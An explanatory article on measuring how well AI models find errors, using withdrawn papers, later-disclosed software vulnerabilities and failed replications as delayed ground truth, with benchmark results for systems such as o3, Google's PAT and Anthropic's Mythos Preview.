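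A recall of 21.1% is about 19 of the 91 errors. At a precision of 6.1%, finding them took about 315 flags, or roughly four per paper. A person checking every flag would have found one recorded error per 16. This is measured precision, so the true precision may be higher.

The results behind the average differ greatly by kind of error. The next table breaks down pass@4, the score over four runs, for the four models that did best on it overall.

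| Type of error (number in SPOT) | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof (37) | 67.5% | 38.4% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Duplicated figure (27) | 0% | 5.5% | 34.9% | 41.1% |
| Inconsistent data (18) | 25.7% | 36.5% | 29.3% | 19.2% |
| Statistical reporting (4) | 88.4% | 57.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Wrong or mislabelled material (3) | 62.7% | 0% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
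| Experimental setup (2) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers come from the detailed results. The main text gives slightly different ones, including 62.6% for o3 on equations and proofs. In both sets, o3 found most of the mathematical errors within four runs but none of the duplicated figures, which make up 30% of the benchmark. GPT-4.1, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, showed nearly the opposite pattern. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of error types, which Son and colleagues had to choose because duplicated figures had dominated the early versions. The last three rows contain nine errors in total, too few to support a firm conclusion.

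In a further experiment, the team removed all the images and tested the models on 48 errors that a reader can detect from the text alone. Most models did better, which suggests that the images had distracted them and may help explain why they missed so much. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4%. But o3's recall fell from 34.6% to 25.7%, so it had apparently been using the figures to understand the paper.

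In the other experiment, the models received only the page containing the error. The experiment excluded mathematical errors, which often depend on definitions given elsewhere. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 8.5 for o3. Part of the difficulty was evidently finding the right place in a long paper, which a critic could make easier by dividing the paper up.

### What the experts saw in the flags

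Son and colleagues gave specialists the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised on a few papers, together with the authors' explanations. The specialists checked whether the grader had overlooked a hit and whether any of the other flags were right.

One paper was a mathematics preprint by Dan Petersen and Orsola Tommasi about configuration spaces, which describe the ways of placing several points in a geometric space. They withdrew it because a gap in the arguments for two central theorems invalidated most of the paper. Both models flagged only Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. According to o3, the paper misquoted a standard result, the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism. The specialist found no mistake there and pointed out that this use of the result is very rare online. Gemini's calculation was reasonable but started from a false premise, much as a student's might after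 misremembering a theorem.

The other main case was a chemistry paper on covalent organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. Its authors had mislabelled several samples, which an attentive reader could have noticed. In one of its flags, o3 instead wrongly alleged that the authors contradicted themselves by reporting that an acid worked best at 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre but always using it at 0.2. The lower figures are concentrations in the final mixture, while 0.2 is the acid's concentration before mixing. The paper doesn't explain the conversion, and o3 failed to infer it.

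Gemini flagged that the paper gave a material's surface area as 1,606 square centimetres per gram. The unit should almost certainly be square metres per gram, which would make the value 10,000 times larger. Of the flags that were not in the record, this was the only one in these case studies that the team accepted as a real error.

There was also a clear success, on a paper arguing that human carbon dioxide emissions hardly affect the climate. The author had used a standard formula for the extra heating caused by a rise in the gas from concentration *C*₀ to *C*:

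**heating = 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀)** watts per square metre

The formula requires the natural logarithm, but the author used the base-10 logarithm. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the correct result is 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7, while the author's version gives 5.35 × 0.301, or 1.6. The o3 model identified the mistake and the resulting error of a factor of 2.3. Gemini missed the mistake.

A critic can check that formula without following the rest of the paper. The gap in the Petersen–Tommasi preprint was in a long argument, and someone had to follow that argument to see it. A handful of papers is too few to establish a general pattern, but this difference fits the specialists' complaint that the models struggled with steps the authors had left implicit.

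### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

A year after SPOT appeared, Google reported much higher scores on part of it. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes PAT, a four-stage system that makes many model calls on each paper.

1. A model divides the paper into segments, each a set of pages on one theme, such as the theory or the experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive.
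2. The same model gives each segment a computing budget, with more for dense or complicated material.
3. Review agents each examine one segment in depth, with the full paper available as context. They run on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends more computation on reasoning, or on another in-house system.
4. A final model combines the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented references or theorems.

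Jayaram and colleagues object that the simpler alternative, running one model many times on the whole paper, overwhelms the person who reads the output. Suppose that each run produces ten flags and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. Ten runs then yield about 100 flags, of which on average one identifies the critical error. Independent runs may also concentrate on the same pages and neglect others. Dividing the paper addresses this problem directly, and the merging stage is meant to keep the output from overwhelming the reader.

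The team tested PAT on the 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT that contain an error in an equation or proof. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors in these papers (55.2%), while PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a paper on Banach spaces, for example, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

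These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 29 errors. The 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 72% for the single call and 74% to 96% for PAT. PAT's advantage over the single call is still too large to be plausibly due to chance.

### How much better than SPOT's 21.1%?

Google's results table lists these two scores next to SPOT's original best of 21.1%, though Jayaram and colleagues concede that the numbers are "not directly comparable". Recall appears to have more than quadrupled in a year, but most of that increase disappears in a fairer comparison.

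o3's 21.1% recall is for all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated figures, none of which it found. Google kept only mathematical errors, where o3 had been strongest. On SPOT's 37 equation and proof errors, o3 found 33.6% in a single run and between 62.6% and 67.5% in at least one of four runs. Those 37 include some errors from other fields, so they don't quite match Google's 29, but they are a much better baseline than all 91. The fairer comparison is about 34% for the single Gemini call and above 60% for PAT, which makes many calls.

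The grading was also more generous. SPOT's rule required both the right location and the right description, so a critic that explained the flaw correctly but placed it in the theorem could lose the point if the recorded location was the lemma behind it. Google's grader accepted any flag that was logically equivalent to the recorded error, and one of the authors checked every decision. This rule is arguably better, and the human check makes false matches less likely, but the rule still raises scores relative to SPOT's. The results on WithdrarXiv-Check show that changing the grader can shift scores by 30 points. Nobody regraded o3's old flags under the new rule, so the models' progress can't be separated from the change in grading.

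The comparison between PAT and the single call is sounder, because both used the same papers, model and grader. But PAT used far more computation, and Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many errors repeated single calls would have found with the same amount. Running o3 four times instead of once had raised its score on mathematical errors by about 34 percentage points, which is also PAT's gain over a single call. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dividing the paper is more efficient than repeating the call, though it may well be.

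The main argument for PAT over repetition is that it raises fewer wrong flags, but the SPOT experiment reports neither precision nor the number of flags per paper. A report with 80 objections would score the same as one with eight if both included the recorded error. The results are also harder to interpret because PAT has access to Google Search and could have found the public notices about the papers.

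Newer models would probably do better still. The most recent models in these results are Gemini 3.1 Pro on SPOT and Claude Sonnet 4 on WithdrarXiv-Check, and neither is still near the frontier. In Litvak's test with errors planted in psychology papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42 of 100, compared with 60 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 71 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. That gap may not carry over to proofs, but it suggests that a single call could have exceeded 55.2% even in mid-2026.

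### Would a check at submission have caught these errors?

Jayaram and colleagues argue from the SPOT result that if arXiv had run a single model call on every submission, it would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers in advance. They also argue that nearly all of the authors would have caught their own errors if they had used PAT.

The first half of this argument, that one call would have produced the right objection about half the time, is reasonable for mathematical papers. WithdrarXiv-Check supports it independently. In that test o3, an older model, named the authors' error in 48.2% of a much larger sample, with stricter grading and at most five flags per paper. The estimate doesn't extend to other kinds of error, such as SPOT's duplicated figures, which Google left out.

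The second half assumes that the authors would have recognised the right objection and acted on it. This is harder to judge, because a check at submission would also cover all the papers that nobody later withdraws. By November 2024, arXiv had received about 2.6 million papers, and authors had withdrawn about 6,000 of them, roughly one in 430, because of critical errors. At that rate, authors would later withdraw about 23 of every 10,000 submissions for this reason, and a model call that finds 55% of such errors would describe the critical error in about 13 of those 23. If the model raised four flags per paper, as o3 did on SPOT, authors would receive about 40,000 flags for the 10,000 submissions. Some flags beyond those 13 would also be correct, since many real errors never lead to a withdrawal, but nobody knows how many.

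Models raise objections to nearly everything if the instructions invite them to. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models read published articles from eight journals and judged whether each contained "clear errors". Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. A spot check found that some of the alleged errors were not errors, some were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible. Larger models may be more discriminating, but these results show that a warning alone is weak evidence of a flaw.

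Each author would have to check only the flags on one paper, which is little work for someone who knows it well. A mathematician can often dismiss a wrong flag in minutes. But authors who have dismissed several in a row may stop reading carefully before they reach the one that matters. Petersen and Tommasi would have gained nothing from the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised about their preprint, because all of them were about the section that was sound. However, some authors in Google's conference trials of PAT fixed serious errors after reading its reports, so at least some authors in SPOT would probably have done the same.

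## Security vulnerabilities disclosed years after the code shipped

Software is the strongest source of delayed ground truth, at least for security vulnerabilities. A programmer who doubts a flag can often run the code and see whether it fails, while a mathematician has to work through the argument. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could use to do harm, such as crashing a server or reading private files. Companies and volunteers have recorded these mistakes for decades, often with the change that fixed them.

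### From the public record to the original mistake

A publicly disclosed vulnerability normally receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Its entry names the product and the affected versions and briefly describes the flaw. The project's version history contains the repair, or patch, as one or more commits, which are recorded changes to the code.

Testers collect patches in bulk by searching commit messages for CVE numbers. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) gathers 702,786 commits this way. A match isn't always a fix, because developers also mention CVE numbers for other purposes, such as security testing.

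The next step is to use the patch to find the commit that introduced the flaw. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the usual method, an algorithm called SZZ. For each line the patch changed, the version-control system Git can show which earlier commit last modified it. If the lines trace back to several commits, the newest gives the vulnerability's minimum age and the oldest gives its maximum.

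SZZ can misdate a flaw when the patch also changes unrelated lines. For example, if a fix deletes an old comment, SZZ may date the flaw to the day someone wrote the comment. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) reports maximum ages of more than 6,000 days for some Android vulnerabilities, which is longer than Android had existed.

A flaw's starting date can be debatable even when its full history is known. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain its history in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. When FFmpeg decodes a common video format, it numbers the slices that make up each frame and keeps a table of which slice each part of the image belongs to. One number in that table means "no slice", but FFmpeg could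 give a real slice the same number. Ordinary videos have far too few slices for this to happen.

The mistake dates from 2003, when FFmpeg first supported the format, and it became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. It was therefore discovered 23 years after it was made and 16 years after it became a vulnerability. 2010 is the better starting date for a test of critics, because a critic that called the 2009 code vulnerable would have been wrong.

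### How long vulnerabilities stay in code

Sixteen years is unusually long. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large 2017 study by Li and Paxson, in which the typical project took a median of 438 days to fix a security bug after introducing it. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the code-hosting company GitHub, puts the time before disclosure at 218 weeks, just over four years.

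The second figure is about three and a half times the first, and GitHub concedes that its method probably overstates the delay. Announcements often list every version up to a certain number as affected, and GitHub counted them all, although the flaw may have entered the code long after the first version. The same report cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that flaws known only to potential attackers typically last five years.

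Published vulnerability lifetimes don't all measure the same period. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) distinguishes the time a flaw is in the source code from the time attackers could exploit it, which starts only when an affected version is released. *The Secret Life of CVEs* measures the period when a flaw was publicly known and possibly unfixed. To determine how long a flaw went unnoticed, a tester needs the time it was in the source code before it was discovered.

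### What a patch can label

A patch shows where the flaw was, which many withdrawal comments don't, and the repaired code can serve as the control. For some flaws, a tool can also confirm a critic's flag without a human judge. AddressSanitizer, for example, stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in Firefox were real, and they credit tools of this kind.

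Checking for a crash works for memory errors, which are common in languages such as C. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoices doesn't crash, so someone has to decide whether the site was meant to show them.

Patches are less reliable as labels for individual functions, the named blocks of code that most test sets use as items. If a developer repairs one function and renames a variable in three others in the same commit, a script that labels every changed function as vulnerable will mislabel the other three. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) cites a finding that more than 40% of the entries in existing datasets have the wrong label. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites a different finding that, depending on the dataset, 20% to 71% of the labels were inaccurate and 17% to 99% of the samples were duplicates.

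Even when a label is correct, scoring a critic against it can be unfair if the critic wasn't shown the code it needed to reach the right answer. For example, a function may open a file and pass it to a second function without closing it, which is fine as long as the second function closes it. If the second function is in a source file the critic never receives, the critic can only guess whether the opened file gets closed.

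### From Devign to PrimeVul

The early test sets contained duplicates and bad labels, which partly explain why models did well on them. For Devign, published in 2019, researchers sorted commits from projects such as FFmpeg by hand, but then labeled the functions changed by a security fix as vulnerable. BigVul, published in 2020, was built from CVE entries.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, which has stricter rules for labeling functions. It counts a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the public description of the vulnerability points to that function. According to Pellew and Raza, a model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68% on BigVul but only 3% on PrimeVul.

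PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions, so testers can measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a system judges correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk have collected the published scores.

| System | Year | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Models with 7 billion parameters, trained for the task | 2024 | 1.6–3.0% |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 12.9% |
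| Four cooperating GPT-4o agents (435 pairs) | 2025 | 18.6% |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk's own selection of models | 2026 | 7–18% |
| A pipeline of several agents (435 pairs) | 2026 | 64% |

The specially trained models labeled both versions safe in 84% to 88% of pairs, so they had learned little beyond the fact that most code is safe. Random guessing would label both versions correctly in 25% of pairs, more than every system in the table except the last, but it would also get both versions wrong in another 25%.

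Two years of progress in language models made little difference to these scores. In the 2026 selection, a small model with 8 billion parameters scored 17%, close to the top. The pipeline that reached 64% first works out how the code is supposed to behave, and no single model given only the function comes near that score. This suggests that the main obstacle is the critic's lack of knowledge about the surrounding program.

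### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The published scores on these pairs count only verdicts. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, also examined the explanations. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Sonnet-5, on 64 pairs of functions. The original version in each pair had a use-after-free flaw, meaning the program keeps using memory it has already released. Two security experts read every answer.

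The models judged 46% to 60% of the functions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs and identified the right type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of cases.

In an example from the paper, the model's verdict is right by accident. A function removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry's memory, and then writes the entry's name to a log. The last step is the flaw, because the name was stored in that memory. The model answered "vulnerable" but blamed an earlier, harmless line, because an outdated comment led it to assume the memory had already been freed. A test that records only the verdict would count this as a success, even though a developer who followed the explanation would repair the wrong line.

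Sonnet-5 supported 44% of its answers with outside knowledge, such as the number of a CVE entry, and the experts judged 61% of these claims wrong. That figure may be too high. In one example, Sonnet-5 cited CVE-2019-6974 for a Linux function. Hu and colleagues object that this entry concerns a reference-counting error, not a use-after-free. But according to the public entry, the reference-counting error is in that function and leads to a use-after-free. The citation was therefore right for the vulnerable version and wrong only for the patched one. It also suggests that Sonnet-5 recognised the code, in which case its verdict is weak evidence of its ability to find such a flaw.

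In a larger test, Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a form about each function, stating which pieces of memory matter, what happens to them at each step, which rule the code breaks, and the verdict. Their auditing system, VERA, then compared the form with the code to find contradictions. The test covered 851 pairs and five types of flaw.

Errors were about as common in forms with a correct verdict as in those with a wrong one. In both groups, 39% of the forms described a change in memory state that the code didn't support. The conclusion conflicted with the preceding steps in 64% of the forms with a correct verdict and 59% of those with a wrong one. The exact rates are uncertain because some of these errors may be slips in filling in a complicated form, and such slips would be equally common in both groups even if the underlying reasoning were sound.

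The comparison of safe and vulnerable code is more convincing. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models judged, every model flagged the same 103 safe ones as vulnerable and missed the same 37 vulnerable ones. The models seem to flag code that looks dangerous.

The models did worst at telling leaks from safe code. For one type of flaw, in which a program fails to release a resource such as an open file, they flagged 75% of the real leaks and 73% of the safe functions. The release may happen in code outside the excerpt, and the models tended to assume a leak when they couldn't see the release.

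### Critics that search a whole project

A critic with access to the entire project can look up the missing code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools with this access. Five were specialised detectors that combine a language model with a fixed procedure for analysing programs. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can search files and run commands without following a fixed procedure. The other four were traditional analysers that apply rules written by people.

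The main test had 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C or C++ projects and 155 in Java. A vulnerability counted as found if the tool reported its recorded location in the code. These totals for the two agents and CodeQL, a widely used traditional tool, are sums of the detailed results.

| Tool | C/C++ (of 110) | Java (of 155) | Recall | Warnings | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
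| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 127 | 72% | 626 | 31% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 | 99 | 62% | 355 | 46% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 | 14% | 1,352 | 3% |

The specialised detectors did much worse than the agents, except on Java resource leaks, where INFERROI found 33 of 50. RepoAudit found only 2 of the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++, although it ran on GPT-5.4, the same model as Codex. IRIS found 43 of the 105 Java flaws within its scope with GPT-4 but only 33 with GPT-5.4. The detectors' rigid procedures apparently limit what a better model can find.

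Many misses occurred because the critic did not recognise where a program requested memory. A memory leak occurs when a program requests memory and never gives it back, and large projects often have their own functions for making these requests. In one case, both agents overlooked such a function in a file of more than 17,000 lines and therefore missed the leak. When Li and colleagues supplied a list of the relevant functions, Claude Code's score on 50 memory leaks rose from 40 to 48, Codex's from 34 to 45, and CodeQL's from 3 to 28.

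The agents' recall may overstate their skill. Li and colleagues switched off internet search, but all 265 vulnerabilities came from existing benchmarks, so the models may have been trained on them. As in other tests of this kind, the measured precision may be too low.

The second experiment addresses both concerns. The tools scanned recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, such as Linux components and the Jenkins build server. In 21 of them, the code included changes made after the training cutoffs of both agents' models. There was no list of right answers, so every sampled warning had to be judged. Codex judged 6,442 warnings and rejected about nine out of ten.

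Codex raised only 44 warnings on the 24 projects and judged 9 of them false. Claude Code raised 131, of which Codex judged 103 false. Using Codex as the judge is a concern because it was also one of the tools being tested. However, people checked up to five accepted and five rejected warnings for each tool on each project. Codex never exceeded either limit, so the check should have covered all of its warnings. Across all tools, people agreed with 94% of the labels they checked.

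Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities in the first test, but on current code Codex had more warnings accepted (35 to Claude Code's 28) and wasted far less of the reader's time. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities either tool missed in the current code.

The traditional tools raised many false alarms. On a multimedia project called gpac, CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings, and 4,827 of them were about code that used a function's result without first checking that there was one. By the project's conventions, these functions always return a result, but CodeQL's rule cannot take such a convention into account.

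Agents have improved quickly at such work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The low scores on PrimeVul pairs are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do when given a whole program.

### Safe code that looks dangerous

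Since a flag that matches no known vulnerability may still be right, Pellew and Raza's benchmark, RealVuln, includes 120 traps. Each trap is code that looks vulnerable but that a person has examined and found safe, so a critic that flags it is certainly wrong. In one type, a login function passes whatever the user typed to a database query. This resembles a classic mistake that lets an attacker rewrite the query, but the library in use handles the input safely.

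Besides the traps, RealVuln has 676 vulnerabilities in 26 Python projects. A flag matches an entry if it names the right file and an acceptable type of flaw and is within ten lines of the recorded location. Flags that match neither a vulnerability nor a trap also count as false, so measured precision isn't fully reliable even with the traps. But flags that match a trap are false alarms that nobody can dispute.

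The main score gives recall much more weight than precision, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. With precision *P* and recall *R*, it is

**F3 = 10*PR* ÷ (9*P* + *R*)**

The choice of score can determine which critic ranks higher. A critic with 90% recall and 30% precision has an F3 of 0.75, while one with 40% recall and 90% precision has an F3 of 0.42. Under F1, which weights recall and precision equally, the second critic scores higher, with 0.55 against 0.45.

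In the actual results for 15 scanners, the choice of metric also changed which one came first. Under F3, scaled to 100, a specialised product called Kolega.Dev led with 73.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7 and the best rule-based tool, Semgrep, with 17.7. Under F1, Sonnet 4.6 led with 60.9 and Kolega.Dev had 52.4. Pellew and Raza develop Kolega.Dev and disclose this conflict of interest. They have published their labels and scoring code so that others can check them.

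The 26 projects in RealVuln are teaching and competition programs whose makers put the vulnerabilities in deliberately. Pellew and Raza note that people wrote these programs before AI-generated code became common, which they consider relevant to contamination. But a model could still have been trained on published solutions, and some of the benchmark's labels are based on such walkthroughs. Pellew and Raza plan to add real CVEs from production software in a later version.

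### Flaws that nobody had reported

A critic can also search current software for vulnerabilities that nobody has disclosed. Carlini and colleagues moved to this kind of test because Mythos Preview had nearly saturated the existing benchmarks, and because a model that finds a known flaw may be remembering it. If nobody had described the flaw before, the training data can't have contained the answer. Korda and Evron give the same reason for testing their system, OpenAnt, on new discoveries.

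A new discovery is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a rediscovery. It can't replace a test on known flaws, though, because laboratories choose which finds to describe and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the program contains. Finding 30 new ones is impressive, but the recall would be 75% if 10 remained undiscovered and 3% if 1,000 did.

An early example was Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero. Its first widely reported find, in 2024, was a memory error in SQLite, a very common database program. According to ITPro, the developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code appeared in an official release. So the flaw was new and had not survived years of use.

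In 2025, Big Sleep found another SQLite vulnerability, which Google Cloud describes as known only to attackers who were about to use it. According to Techzine, years of manual inspection and fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many random inputs, had not found it. Google's analysts had already seen signs of the planned attack but couldn't identify the flaw behind it. The search therefore started with strong evidence that a flaw existed, which a critic normally doesn't have.

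The best example from Google is a flaw in the Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that an agent running on Gemini found it in early 2026, after more than 13 years in the code. An attacker who already controlled one part of the browser could have used it to read files on the user's computer. SecurityWeek reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-3545, has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and that Google patched it in Chrome 145.

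Google also fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google doesn't say how many of these bugs AI found. By March, outside researchers had already sent Google more reports than in all of 2025.

The oldest vulnerability Anthropic has found and published is in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The faulty code handles data lost in internet connections. It was added in 1998, and the flaw went unnoticed for 27 years, although it could have let an outsider crash the machine.

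For this search, Carlini and colleagues ran copies of the model on the program without internet access and asked each, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Each copy started from a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same flaw, and the most promising files came first. The model could run the program to test suspected flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

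The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

### How many of the new findings hold up?

Anthropic has since applied its models to hundreds of open-source projects. This work is part of Project Glasswing, a programme that began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure important software. These are the running totals from Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

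| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because the reviewers prioritized flaws that seemed severe. It also doesn't cover all the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 (63%) without an outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

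The number of patches is growing. In May, the mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard as listing 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 patches. Patches covered 6% of the reports then, compared with 12% in November. The unpatched reports may still be correct, since patches take time and volunteers maintain many of these projects. Anthropic calls patches a slow measure, but a more reliable one than the firms' verdicts.

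The models are less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May, Anthropic reported weaker results from a larger sample. Of 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, 1,587 were valid, but only 1,094 (62% of the total) deserved one of those two ratings.

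The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates, and questions whether the 94.2% can be right. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared these claims with the dashboard for the German website KIberblick and found them only partly justified. The dashboard lists 629 patches, nearly three times VulnCheck's number.

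The duplicates are also weak evidence against the models, because a flaw that someone else has already reported is real. Anthropic openly counts duplicates as valid, though they reduce the number of new discoveries.

VulnCheck's most serious evidence comes from curl, a data-transfer program that billions of devices use. VulnCheck recounts that in an early round, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Later, curl published 34 reports from OSS Scanner, the free service Anthropic launched in October. By November, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and left nine undecided.

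The maintainers accepted six of the 25 reports they had decided on, or 24%. This figure comes from a single, unusually well-inspected project, so few easy flaws are left to find. Some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that have no effect on security. Maintainers may also apply a different standard from the outside firms. The firms decide whether a flaw exists, and Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainers consider it outside the threats their program is meant to withstand.

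## Studies that failed to replicate

A psychology experiment can lead to a false claim even when every step in the paper is sound, for example if the researchers happened to get an unusual group of participants. Examining the paper therefore often can't show whether the claim is true, whereas the maintainers of curl could settle most of Anthropic's reports by examining the code. Other researchers have to run the study again, and their result can serve as delayed ground truth for a critic that reads only the original paper.

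Replicating a study means running it again, not just rechecking its results, which is called reproduction. Suppose 80 students take a memory test, half of them with music playing, and the music group scores higher. Repeating the original analysis on the same 80 scores is a reproduction, while repeating the experiment with 300 new students is a replication. A failed reproduction usually points to a problem in the data, the code or the description of the method. A failed replication may mean that the music has no effect, but the original paper could still be free of mistakes.

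Reproducing a result from the original data takes fewer resources than replicating the study, but it is often impossible because the data are unavailable. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and found that data were available for only 24%. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), they tested 143 papers and recovered the published result at least approximately in 74% and precisely in 54%.

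### What a failed replication establishes

The label for the invented network preprint was an admission that Lemma 4 was false, with an explanation of why. A failed replication is a weaker label because it is only evidence about whether the claim is true and doesn't identify a faulty step. A grader therefore can't use it to check the specific flaws a critic flags. The tester can only ask the critic how likely the claim is to replicate and compare that forecast with the outcome.

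The outcome can also be misleading. By the usual rule, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect (at the 5% level) in the same direction as the original. If there is no real effect, chance still produces a significant result 5% of the time, and half of those results point in the original direction. A false claim therefore replicates with a probability of 2.5%. A true claim replicates with a probability called the *power* of the replication, which grows with the sample and the size of the effect. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a claim is false after a failure:

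**P(false | failure)** = P(false) × 0.975 ÷ [P(false) × 0.975 + P(true) × (1 − power)]

If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the prior probabilities cancel. With 90% power, the probability that the claim is false after a failed replication is 0.975 ÷ (0.975 + 0.10), or 0.91. With 50% power, it is 0.975 ÷ (0.975 + 0.50), or 0.66. The same reasoning applies to successful replications.

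| Power of the replication | Claim is false, given a failure | Claim is true, given a success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Successful replications are reliable labels even when power is low, but failed ones are not. Among 100 failures at 50% power, about 34 of the claims would be true, and a critic that correctly defended them would lose points. If a claim had an 80% chance of being true before the replication, a failure at 50% power raises the probability that it is false to only 33%, so the claim is still more likely true than false.

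Published effects tend to be too large, because a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to reach significance. Replicators usually calculate power as if the original estimate were correct, so they tend to overestimate it. Calculated this way, the median power of the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) was 99.6%. But the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. With 545 people, the median sample size of the replications, a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about 65% of the time. If a claim was equally likely to be true or false before a replication with that power, the probability that it is false after the replication fails is about 0.74.

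Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate the spread of true effects in three fields instead of assuming even odds. They call an effect "near-null" if a replication of the original size would have less than a 5% chance of finding it. In experimental economics, a just-significant finding (p = 0.05) has a 0.16 probability of being near-null. A successful replication of the same size lowers this to 0.02, while a failed one raises it only to 0.21. In experimental social science, a failed replication raises the probability from 0.76 to 0.82. A failed replication changes the probability little in both fields because original studies with such p-values typically had low power, and replications of the same size do too.

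A replication may also fail because it tested something slightly different from the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus mattered.

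Even after a replication has been run, whether it counts as a success depends on the criterion used. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 published criteria to their replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which favours success because the original result was positive. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect lay within the replication's margin of error. A tester has to choose the criterion before seeing the critic's forecasts, because choosing it afterwards could determine the critic's score.

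### Where the outcomes come from

Most of the outcomes come from a few large projects in which teams repeated many studies under a common protocol.

| Project | Studies repeated |
|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 100 findings from three psychology journals, published in 2008 |
| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 laboratory experiments from two leading journals, 2011–2014 |
| Social science (2018) | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, 2010–2015 |
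| Many Labs 2 (2018) | 28 psychology studies, mostly with much larger samples than the originals |
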